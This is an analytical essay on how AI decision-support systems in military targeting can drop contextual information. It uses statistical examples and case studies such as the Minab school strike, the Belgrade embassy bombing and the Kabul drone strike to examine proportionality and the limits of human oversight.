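For the first premise, Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, relies partly on the Red Cross's commentary on the protocol, which leaves commanders "a fairly broad margin of judgement" and asks for common sense and good faith. She also insists that proportionality is the last safeguard, to be considered only for harm that remains after every feasible precaution. A staff that begins by asking whether three deaths are acceptable may never ask whether it could wait until three in the morning. This is perhaps her most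 practical point, and it applies with or without AI.

In Vietnam the Americans scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control, but officials manipulated the data and the scores did not match conditions on the ground. Critics named the error of ignoring whatever is hard to measure after Robert McNamara, then defence secretary. After 2001 planners estimated civilian deaths with population-density tables and software, including a tool nicknamed "Bugsplat". Dorsey points out that these models often omitted secondary explosions and longer-term effects, which might include the loss of clean water after a strike near a pumping station. The American military also set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed approval from someone more senior. It was reportedly 30 during the invasion of Iraq.

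Dorsey has less evidence for the third premise. She describes AI systems that pick out targets, feed estimates of civilian harm and suggest strikes, but she does not identify one that computes whether the harm would be excessive. She is more convincing about what commanders don't see. A system may offer three courses of action without showing how many others there were or how it ranked them, and she compares this to looking at the world through a straw.

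The fourth premise is psychological. Dorsey expects commanders to show automation bias, to adjust too little from the first number they see, and to lose skills they no longer practise. Psychologists have found all three effects, but her evidence, which includes a study of doctors' ability to detect cancer, comes from outside military command. This evidence makes the danger plausible, which is mostly what she claims, since she writes of what these systems "risk" doing.

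She also makes the stronger claim that such systems will always lack the flexibility for qualitative judgement, partly because they process data deterministically. But elsewhere in the article she describes language models as probabilistic, and the fact that some models missed subtle meanings in tests doesn't show that later ones will. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication* (2023), Taylor Woodcock, another legal scholar, concluded more cautiously that these systems "currently" cannot make the judgements that proportionality requires. The case for having a human decide what is "excessive" doesn't depend on these systems remaining inflexible, because a flexible one would still be applying somebody's view of what a launcher is worth.

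### Numbers before AI, and numbers as a check

Militaries estimated collateral damage numerically long before they used machine learning, and Dorsey accepts and builds on this history. She argues that AI still deserves particular concern because it works faster and on more targets, and because it enters the legal reasoning itself, whereas earlier weapons only gave lawyers something new to reason about. This argument only partly succeeds. The cut-off value, a fixed number of acceptable deaths, was a policy, and the Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018 without giving up its software. A military could apply such a cut-off using a paper table, or use an advanced AI system without one. Speed is a better reason to worry about AI in particular, because a staff with ten targets a day can argue about each estimate and a staff with several hundred probably can't.

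Having to give a number can also restrain a commander. A commander who only has to say that the harm "did not seem excessive" is hard to contradict. If he has to write down that he expects three deaths, his superior can question the estimate before the strike, and investigators can compare it with the actual death toll afterwards. The cut-off value was meant to send difficult decisions to senior officers, not to define what was lawful. Where it was zero, a commander had to ask someone senior before approving any strike that he expected to kill a civilian. But a limit of 30 may also make 29 expected deaths seem acceptable, and Dorsey thinks that commanders who got used to such limits began to treat them as the standard.

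Her own recommendations rely on counting. She wants militaries to measure the same kinds of civilian harm before and after each strike, so they can see where their estimates are consistently wrong. This would give commanders the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs. She opposes letting a number settle the decision, and one can agree with her and still want more and better numbers.

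The Red Cross doesn't reject these systems either. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, accepts that well-designed and properly used systems may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm, for example by helping planners choose a less destructive weapon. It also notes, without objecting, that some states already computerise their estimates of civilian casualties and that commanders use these as one source among several. This is largely compatible with Dorsey's position, because she too says that such systems can inform a judgement as long as they don't replace it. It does count against the stronger view that the calculation itself is wrong.

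The Red Cross is also not confident that the benefits will appear. Droege, its chief legal officer, told diplomats in *UN Security Council* that promoters had once advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery, and that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. Her scepticism about promoters' claims is reasonable, but comparing these wars with others can't isolate the effect of AI, because they also differ in where the armies fought and how much civilian harm their governments would tolerate. Nobody knows how many people would have died if the same armies had planned the same campaigns without AI.

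### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC attached sixteen preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems to its 2025 submission, several of which address missing context. It says developers should use data that represents the place where the system will operate, including where its civilians live and how they move. They should also let users see how old the data is and challenge the output. Commanders should never base a legal assessment on the output alone, and should check it against all other intelligence reasonably available. Armed forces should maintain what soldiers call tactical patience, if necessary by deliberately slowing down at certain points. After operations, they should review both how people responded to the system and whether it worked, and suspend it if they find a serious problem. The ICRC would exclude some uses altogether, above all in the command and control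 of nuclear weapons.

ICRC officials repeated the organisation's central demand throughout 2026. In June, Mosquini (2026) warned in *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* that faster decisions sometimes leave less time to verify targets or assess proportionality. In November, the ICRC's president addressed the Security Council. The ICRC published her speech (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*) under a title stating that no technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. According to El Balad's *الصليب الأحمر يحذر*, an Arabic-language news report, she said that a human must assess every attack even if a system can apply the law accurately. She wanted clear and binding international rules rather than an end to all military uses of AI.

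The campaign group Article 36 goes further. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) call on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until such rules exist. That would rule out a list of suspected fighters, and probably also a system that spots launchers more accurately than a tired analyst, so states would have to give up much more than the Red Cross asks them to.

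In the related debate on autonomous weapons, Russia, the United States and other countries oppose new binding treaties because they consider existing law sufficient, according to *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Week's *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* reports that American officials also do not want to limit their ability to fight in a possible war against China. A review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a clear mandate to start negotiations.

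The argument for relying on existing law is stronger for decision support than for autonomous weapons, because a person still approves the attack and bears the existing legal duties. The Red Cross agrees that existing law is the starting point and already applies to AI. But the duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target doesn't specify how many targets an officer may approve in an hour or what his screen must show when he approves them. A government that wants no new treaty could still set rules on both in orders to its own staffs.

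## How contextual information is lost before it reaches the decision-maker

Every decision-support system leaves something out, so the argument's second premise is true in a weak sense, but it supports the critics' case only if the missing context would change a decision. Context can go missing in six ways. It may never have been recorded, or it may be in a database that the system cannot reach. It may be out of date, or it may have been lost when somebody fitted the case to a category. The system may hold it but not display it. Some context, such as what a commander is trying to achieve, is not a fact that anyone could have looked up.

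### Six ways to lose context

A caller to a child-abuse hotline may hesitate or contradict herself. The call-taker hears this, but the model works from the family's administrative records. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) uses the hotline as an example of context that nobody records. It also describes a hospital where software follows hours of readings from bedside monitors while a doctor notices a change in the patient's mood. Language models that read free text may recover some of these impressions if somebody writes them down. In earlier studies, call-takers also told interviewers that they were unsure which information the model had, so they could not tell whether a worrying fact was already part of the score.

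Sometimes an organisation has the information but stores it in a system that isn't connected to the model. An algorithm might predict from brain-wave recordings alone whether a comatose patient will recover after a cardiac arrest, while the patient's other test results are in a separate file. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that a site in Minab had changed, but the note was in a tool with no link to the official target database.

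A record can also become false between the time someone enters it and the time someone acts on it. For example, soldiers may leave a barracks, or a violent partner may move out of the household. The entry looks the same, and a user who cannot see its date has no reason to doubt it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that the Minab strike relied on outdated targeting data. Even an army's information about its own troops varies in age, because units with poor communications report late. A map may therefore use the same symbol to show where one platoon was a minute ago and where another was that morning.

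Grouping measurements into categories removes detail. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, analysed data on 14,199 pneumonia patients and found a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of them. Zero meant that staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so apparently every rate in that range had been entered as zero. The model could not distinguish a heart rate of 70 beats per minute from one of 115, although the normal range for adults is roughly 60 to 100.

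Developers lose context in a similar way when they use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they care about. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, mentions the use of health-care costs to estimate how much care people need. A man who lives two hours from the nearest clinic and seldom goes there will cost little, so he will seem healthy. More data may not correct this error, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common advice to give a model all the data available. If developers added the distance to the clinic, for example, the model would probably predict costs better and needs worse, because it would learn to score people who live far away as needing less care.

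The system may hold the context but not show it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of displaying a forecast. A screen could show a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it could show that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same three indicators. A commander who sees the indicators may realise that one of them, a crowd in the main square, is due to a football match. A longer version of this work, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, 2025), warns against giving a senior commander a tool built to summarise reports for trained intelligence officers, because he may lack the background to notice what a summary missed. Still, an output has to leave out most of the data to be useful, since an officer who had to read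 all of Maven's sources would be no better off than without it.

Finally, a staff may know every bridge in a province but not whether the general wants to cross the river or stop the enemy from crossing it. Destroying the bridges would help stop the enemy but ruin the general's own crossing. Once he decides, somebody can enter his answer in the system, but until then there is nothing to enter. According to a 2020 paper on AI in war from Brookings, a Washington think tank, even junior personnel will need a grasp of politics and local conditions, because somebody has to decide which predictions are worth making and what to do about them.

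### A thousand identical sites

When the missing context is a fact, probability theory can show what the decision-maker loses. Let Y be the outcome that matters, such as whether a site is military. Let X be the recorded information that the system uses, and U any relevant information that it does not use. At best, the system can estimate P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X. A person who also sees U could use P(Y|X,U). But U becomes her private information only if she sees it, and she may not, for example when it is in somebody else's database that neither she nor the system can reach.

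Suppose 1,000 sites have identical records, which list the same size, fence and distance from a known base. Of these sites, 950 are military and 50 are civilian. Recent satellite pictures show play markings, such as a hopscotch grid painted on the ground, at 40 of the civilian sites and 10 of the military ones. The records do not include these markings.

| | Military | Civilian | Total | Chance that a site is military |
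|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play markings | 10 | 40 | 50 | 20% |
| No play markings | 940 | 10 | 950 | 98.9% |
| All sites | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 95% |

The system gives 95 per cent for every site, but an analyst who checks for markings can give 20 per cent for some and about 98.9 per cent for the rest.

The 95 per cent is correct as an average. If inspectors visited all 1,000 sites, they would find exactly as many military ones as the system predicted, so a test that compares predictions with results would turn up nothing wrong. The system has averaged over the two kinds of site in proportion to how common they are:

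P(Y|X) = P(Y|X, markings) × P(markings|X) + P(Y|X, no markings) × P(no markings|X)

Here that is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.989 × 0.95, or about 0.95. A larger model or more computing power could not improve on this figure without new information, because the 1,000 records are identical.

### When the missing fact matters

U can improve the estimate only if it contains information about Y that X does not. If every site with play markings also had a school's name in its record, looking for the markings would not improve the estimate. A better estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold at which people would act differently.

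Say a staff attacks a site only if the chance that it is military is at least 90 per cent. That threshold suits someone who thinks hitting a civilian site is nine times as bad as leaving a military one alone. Relying on the system, the staff would attack all 1,000 sites, 50 of them civilian. If the staff knew about the markings, it would attack only the 950 unmarked sites, hitting 10 civilian sites and sparing 10 military ones. Counting each spared military site as a loss of 1 and each civilian site hit as 9, the total loss falls from 450 to 100.

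Economists measure the value of information in this way. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define it as the reduction in expected loss for someone who makes the best possible use of the information. What matters is the value it adds to whatever the person already has. They apply this to what a system adds to a doctor's knowledge, but it works equally well for what a person adds to a system:

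value of U, given X = value of X and U together − value of X alone

For the play markings, this comes to 350 over the thousand sites. This figure is an upper limit because an analyst who sees the markings may still misjudge what they mean. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise treats the value of such information as an upper limit on the improvement it could bring.

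The effect of the markings depends on the threshold for attack. At 99 per cent, they would make no difference, because the staff would attack no site whether it knew about them or not. At 97 per cent, knowing about them would lead to more attacks, because the system's 95 per cent would be too low for any attack but the 98.9 per cent for unmarked sites would be high enough. The staff would then attack 950 sites that it would otherwise have left alone, 10 of them civilian. More context can reassure commanders just as easily as it can hold them back, though people who call for it often seem to assume that it will hold them back.

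Two pieces of information can also be valuable together even when neither is useful alone. Amin and colleagues describe a disease so rare that neither the doctor nor the AI can be confident enough alone to start treatment. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the disease and doctors start treatment once its probability reaches 50 per cent. A pattern in the laboratory results is 20 times as common among patients with the disease, and a bedside sign that only the doctor notices is 60 times as common. The laboratory pattern alone raises the probability to about 2 per cent, and the bedside sign alone to about 6 per cent. If the two occur independently among patients with the disease and among those without it, together they raise the probability to about 55 per cent. A hospital that tested the bedside sign by itself might wrongly conclude that nobody needed to look for it.

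Researchers can test whether people have information that a model lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, begin with two patients whose chest X-rays are identical. If a doctor can tell better than chance which of them has a collapsed lung, she must have information that is not in the X-ray. In practice no two X-rays are identical, so the researchers look for groups of patients whom no model of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, and check whether doctors' opinions still predict who is ill within each group.

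They prove that using those opinions will reduce the model's average squared error by at least 4 × Cov², minus a small allowance for approximation. Cov is the covariance between opinion and outcome, a measure of how closely the two vary together. For example, if an analyst answers "military" whenever she sees no play markings, her answers have a covariance of 0.0375 with the truth, which guarantees a reduction of about 0.006. The error actually falls by more than that, from 0.0475 to about 0.018.

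In the X-ray data, doctors were no more accurate than the models on average, but their judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30 per cent of patients. This is some of the better evidence for the second premise, though it also suggests that the doctors had little to add for most patients. They may have read the picture in a way that the models had not learned, so the result does not show that they had facts the X-ray lacked. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) explains that if experts add information, an organisation should look for ways to combine their predictions with the model's, even if the experts are less accurate overall, but that it could automate the task or restrict overrides if they add none.

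### The asthma patients

So far the system has estimated P(Y|X) correctly. But that estimate comes from data on past cases, and information missing from the data can make even a correct estimate dangerous to act on.

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program, which produced rules that people could read, learned that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma so serious in pneumonia patients that those who had it usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care. People with asthma probably also noticed breathing trouble and sought help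 sooner. Fewer of them died because of this care.

The program had learned the chance of death for asthmatic patients who received intensive care, but a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know the chance of death without it. None of the 46 pieces of information about each patient recorded whether the patient had received intensive care. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent asthmatic patients home, they would have missed the treatment that made the rule true.

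The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. In one dataset it scored 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the number responsible and change it. They could have corrected the neural network for asthma too, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they couldn't see, for instance about pregnant women, if they had also received unusually intensive treatment.

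Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the same datasets, and asthma again appeared protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

The researchers noticed the asthma rule before any trial on patients, so the case is evidence of a danger, not of actual harm. They noticed it because the rule was visible and the doctors knew how hospitals treated people with asthma, context that the data lacked.

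The dataset also contains an example that supports the opposing view. The model predicted lower risk for patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney trouble. Doctors probably do not order the test for people who look well, so the missing result carried some of their unrecorded impression, and the model recovered a little of U from X. It could no longer do this if the hospital began testing everyone on arrival.

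### Outcomes that nobody observed

Developers train and test models on past cases with known outcomes, called labels. In many fields, people learn the outcome only if someone makes a particular decision. A court learns whether a defendant would return for his hearing only if the judge releases him, and a child-protection agency learns what an investigation would find only if it carries one out. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, named this difficulty.

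In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls that as a graduate student he advised a company that made very small loans. If a model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, he could look up whether the borrower had repaid it. If the model would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment record to look up. He could therefore test the model only where it was stricter than the officers.

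*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes the problem. Let D be 1 if somebody made the decision that reveals the outcome, and 0 otherwise. The available labels let a model learn P(Y|X, D=1), the probability among the cases that people selected. If people select cases using only X, this equals P(Y|X), and the model can learn correctly from the cases it has. If they also use U, the two probabilities generally differ.

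In the example of the thousand sites, suppose analysts see the play markings and remove all 50 marked sites from the target list. The staff attacks the other 950, and later assessments find that 940 were military. Developers train a new model on these results. Every site still has the same record, so the new model will give each one a 98.9 per cent probability of being military, including the marked sites, where the true figure is 20 per cent. By correctly removing the marked sites, the analysts have raised the model's estimate for the sites where it is most wrong. If the army then decided that the model was accurate enough to do without the analysts' check, it would start to hit the sites they had been removing.

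Holstein and colleagues point out that the usual statistical corrections for selection assume that people had no relevant information that the model lacked. Where context is missing, this assumption is the one most likely to be false. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) both address the harder case, in which past decision-makers had unrecorded information. The data may then give only a range for how well an algorithm would perform.

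Researchers can narrow the range by using the differences between decision-makers. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have jailed, so researchers can see what those defendants do. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) highlights cases on which all the experts agree. If no analyst ever approves a marked site, there are no outcomes for marked sites, and the model can only extrapolate from unmarked ones. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes learning from the experts' shared decisions as well as from known outcomes. The model would then learn to avoid marked sites if somebody also recorded the markings, but it would learn the experts' shared prejudices just as readily.

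D'Amour explains a randomised trial method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which chance determines whether each decision-maker gets AI help. The trial can show whether people decide better with the help than without it, even though many outcomes remain unknown, but it cannot show exactly how well the AI would do alone. Suppose loan officers refused some applicants whom the model would have accepted, and these people made up 10 per cent of all applicants. The model would have avoided a mistake on every one of them if they would all have repaid, and added a mistake on every one if they would all have defaulted. The officers' records don't show whether these people would have repaid, so a claim that an algorithm outperforms people deserves as much scrutiny as a claim that people know better.

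### When the setting changes

CSET wants commanders to ask what a decision-support system is for, whether its data supports its conclusions, and how people will understand and use its outputs. On the first question, it warns about what it calls context shifts, because models tend to fail in settings that differ in important ways from the setting of their training data.

A change of setting can make the inputs look different. Probasco and colleagues show overhead pictures from Houston, Russia and Germany, and note that a model trained to find flooded buildings in Houston would not necessarily find them in the other two places. A program that classifies the mood of social-media posts in one dialect of Arabic may misjudge posts in another. Inputs can also look the same but mean something different. When the pandemic changed people's habits in 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic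 and supply chains well began to fail.

In the example of the thousand sites, the 95 per cent figure depends on how common play markings are. A neighbouring province might have another 1,000 sites with the same record, but with markings on 400 of them because the army there has handed old barracks to the education ministry. If marked and unmarked sites are each as likely to be military as before, about 67 per cent of all the sites there are military, but the system will still give 95 per cent. An analyst who looks for the markings can still use 20 per cent for marked sites and 98.9 per cent for unmarked ones, because these estimates do not depend on how many sites are marked. Her estimates would also be wrong if the markings came to mean something different, for instance if the enemy began to paint hopscotch grids on its depots.

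Users do not always notice such a failure. They can easily spot the error when a model labels every lake a flooded building, but a figure of 95 per cent looks just as plausible in the new province as in the old one. CSET therefore recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their units may use a system, and adjust or end its use as conditions change. It compares this with how the US Navy uses a gun that defends its ships. The gun can fire by itself, but crews switch on that mode only under strict conditions.

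### Predicting missiles and predicting people

CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about what people will do. A program can work out where a ballistic missile will land because the laws are well known and engineers can test the result. Weather is harder to predict, and forecasts are reliable for only about a week even though meteorologists have enormous amounts of data and understand the physics well. Nobody has similar laws for uprisings. Analysts can observe people's opinions only indirectly, through what they say and do, and there have been at most hundreds of uprisings to learn from.

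Simulations can make up for scarce data about missiles because engineers can check the simulations against real flights, but nobody can check a simulated society this way. Data are also scarce in war because the enemy hides its rarest and most valuable equipment. Probasco and colleagues add that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models that are not based on physics.

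Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect records. A thousand tosses can establish that a coin is fair, but nobody can use them to predict how the next toss will land. CSET compares "What will my enemy do next?" to guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Like the general who has not decided about the bridges, an enemy commander may not yet have chosen between two roads, in which case even a spy in his headquarters could not report his choice.

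CSET's own examples show that the division between physics and people is a little too neat. Models predicted traffic and shopping, which are both human behaviour, well for years because millions of people repeat the same journeys and purchases and have no reason to mislead the model. The models failed when the routine changed. It is probably more useful for a commander to ask whether the behaviour is frequent and stable, and whether anyone gains by altering it. Supply trucks that leave a depot every morning may be quite predictable until their commander realises that somebody is predicting them. According to the Brookings paper, a clever adversary will respond to good predictions in this way, by changing the problem.

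Probasco and colleagues think traditional intelligence analysis is more valuable than AI where observations are scarce, because analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the particular case. This is plausible for an analyst who has followed one militia for ten years. But analysts have also seen few uprisings, and Kahneman and Klein distrusted expert intuition in long-range political forecasting. An analyst may well know things about a country that no database contains and still be unable to predict whether its people will revolt.

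## Military strikes in which relevant context was missing

After a mistaken strike, investigators can sometimes identify the missing fact and the people who had it. It is harder to determine whether an AI system caused the mistake, hid it, sped up the process so much that nobody could check it, or failed to correct it. This section starts with the American attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 because many insiders have talked about it, although the US military has published almost nothing.

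### The school in Minab

Anyone can check the site's history in commercial satellite images. Almost everything the public knows about events inside the American military comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, including some who took part in the Pentagon's investigation.

In 2013 the school shared a compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2016, according to the news site SAN, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, by Bloomberg's reporters in the Los Angeles Times, describes a 2018 picture that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

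The American analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. It also cites the New York Times, which found that targeting staff were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the imagery was taken after the fence went up, so its age cannot fully explain the mistake.

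The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. Congress's auditors called it "unable to meet current needs" in 2020, but its replacement is years late. It supplies both the target lists and the no-strike lists, so one wrong entry can put a school among the possible targets and keep it off the no-strike list. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the critical records.

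Analysts had far less time before the attack on Iran. They began with the targets they thought most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, according to Antena 3 CNN's Romanian account of a July CNN report. This was a reasonable way to protect troops, but it left fixed sites such as the one in Minab until later, and the bombing started before the analysts had finished.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Staff had entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff took hours to draw up such lists and assess how each target served the operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that much of this work took several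 minutes with Maven.

In an interview clip shown in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. Working twelve hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes for each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so the real time per target may be longer.

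Nobody from the civilian-harm team at Central Command, the American command for the Middle East, reviewed the site. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut them by roughly 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Officials blamed the lack of a review on both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Reviews were customary but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about this site. But the team usually mapped the civilians around a target, and the school operated openly.

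Target vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a target, is also optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, but SAN reports nobody had fully re-vetted the old information about this target.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg's later reports give more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab counted 156, and Amnesty International gives the same total. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks down the prosecutor's count: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Iranian state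 media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

### Who knew that the record was old

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. In the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools quite often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Palantir has since added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target, so Maven could probably have done more checking, but this does not mean that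 anyone had asked for it.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts CNN's report of 7 July, in which three sources said that the system for developing targets carried warnings that some records were years old and needed checking again. Antena 3 adds that a senior officer had to approve any target flagged in this way before it could go on the strike list. Senior commanders set the warnings aside and approved the targets. Two of the sources said that the commanders did this to save time, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment, citing the investigation. It is unclear whether the warnings also appeared on Maven's screens.

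If CNN's sources are right, commanders knew they lacked current information but did not know the building was a school. Many of the targets on the list had intelligence more than ten years old. An officer who sees the same warning about age on many records knows that something may have changed at those sites, but cannot tell which building has children inside. Officers could still have ordered a new picture of each flagged site or postponed those strikes. Pictures from December 2025 show dozens of people apparently playing in the school yard, so a new picture would probably have been enough to identify the school.

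On this evidence, people made the original mistake and Maven passed it on. The entry had presumably been correct when the whole compound was military, and nobody changed it afterwards. Maven probably made matters worse by letting staff process so many targets that nobody examined any of them closely. Its display may also have made an old entry look as if it had been checked. But haste cannot fully explain the error, since analysts had reviewed the building several times in years when no attack was imminent.

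### Legal findings and the unpublished investigation

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike and another American attack on the same day were war crimes. It said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". International courts have generally required intent or recklessness to convict anyone of attacking civilians, so an officer who is merely negligent may break the rule on precautions without committing a war crime.

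CNN's account would help a prosecutor, because an officer who approves a target despite a warning knows that he is taking a risk. The officer's lawyer could answer that the military base next door was real and that the warning didn't mention civilians. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The lawyer would find it harder to argue that current information was unavailable, because anyone could buy a satellite picture of the playground.

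Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, called the decision to attack based on such old intelligence "inexcusable", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. Amnesty International considers the strike unlawful because the evidence indicates that the United States did not take all feasible precautions. It also says that Iran should move civilians away from military sites where possible.

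The Pentagon appears not to have published its investigation. The commander of Central Command appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it, and the general's report went in for review in April. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff they meant to hold the report back until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could put off that deadline by not declaring the report finished. Its official position is that the investigation is continuing, though insiders say the work has been nearly complete for months.

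### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO made a similar mistake without any comparable AI. An American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, killing three Chinese journalists. The crew believed the building was the headquarters of the Yugoslav arms-procurement agency.

In May 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, mistaking it for a Yugoslav military procurement agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that his staff had the agency's street address but no map with house numbers for that street. An officer estimated the position from the numbers on parallel streets and chose the wrong building. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but military and intelligence databases still listed it at its old address across the river. Reviewers checked the target against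 those databases and found no embassy. Further reviews added little because they relied on the same records.

One intelligence officer suspected that the procurement agency was in a different building, although he did not know that the targeted building was an embassy. He raised his doubts with colleagues, including staff at the military headquarters in Naples, but nobody with the authority to stop the attack acted on them. Nobody consulted the American officials who knew where the embassy was. The Chinese government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

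In both cases, the official database was out of date and someone's doubts never entered the formal process. The embassy was the only target the CIA itself proposed during the campaign, so the agency's staff did not have to divide their attention among hundreds of targets. A slow process run by people can evidently fail in the way critics of Maven fear.

The number of targets still matters. If one record in a thousand contains an error this serious, a staff that strikes 100 targets will probably never encounter one, but a staff that strikes 13,000, as in the war with Iran, should expect about 13. Software that only speeds up targeting can therefore lead to more mistaken strikes, even if it makes no mistakes of its own. To keep the number of mistaken strikes the same, it would also have to lower the error rate in proportion.

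### The drone strike in Kabul

American forces had plenty of current information before they fired on a car in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and American forces expected another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drones followed a car of that kind for about eight hours while its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, made stops around the city and loaded containers into it. Analysts thought the containers held explosives, but they held water that Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, was bringing home. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

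No public account attributes an important role in this strike to an AI system. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who reviewed it for the Pentagon, found no violation of the law of war and blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The analysts had interpreted each stop in light of the attack they expected. Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. He recommended assigning someone on the strike team to challenge its assumptions.

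Ahmadi's employer could have explained his errands, but nobody watching the car knew who he was. A longer video would probably not have helped, because the analysts would still have taken him for a bomber. The case casts doubt on the idea that commanders would recover the missing context by watching the raw footage instead of relying on a label.

### A vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. That night, helicopters also fired on a vehicle about 300 metres away. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm.

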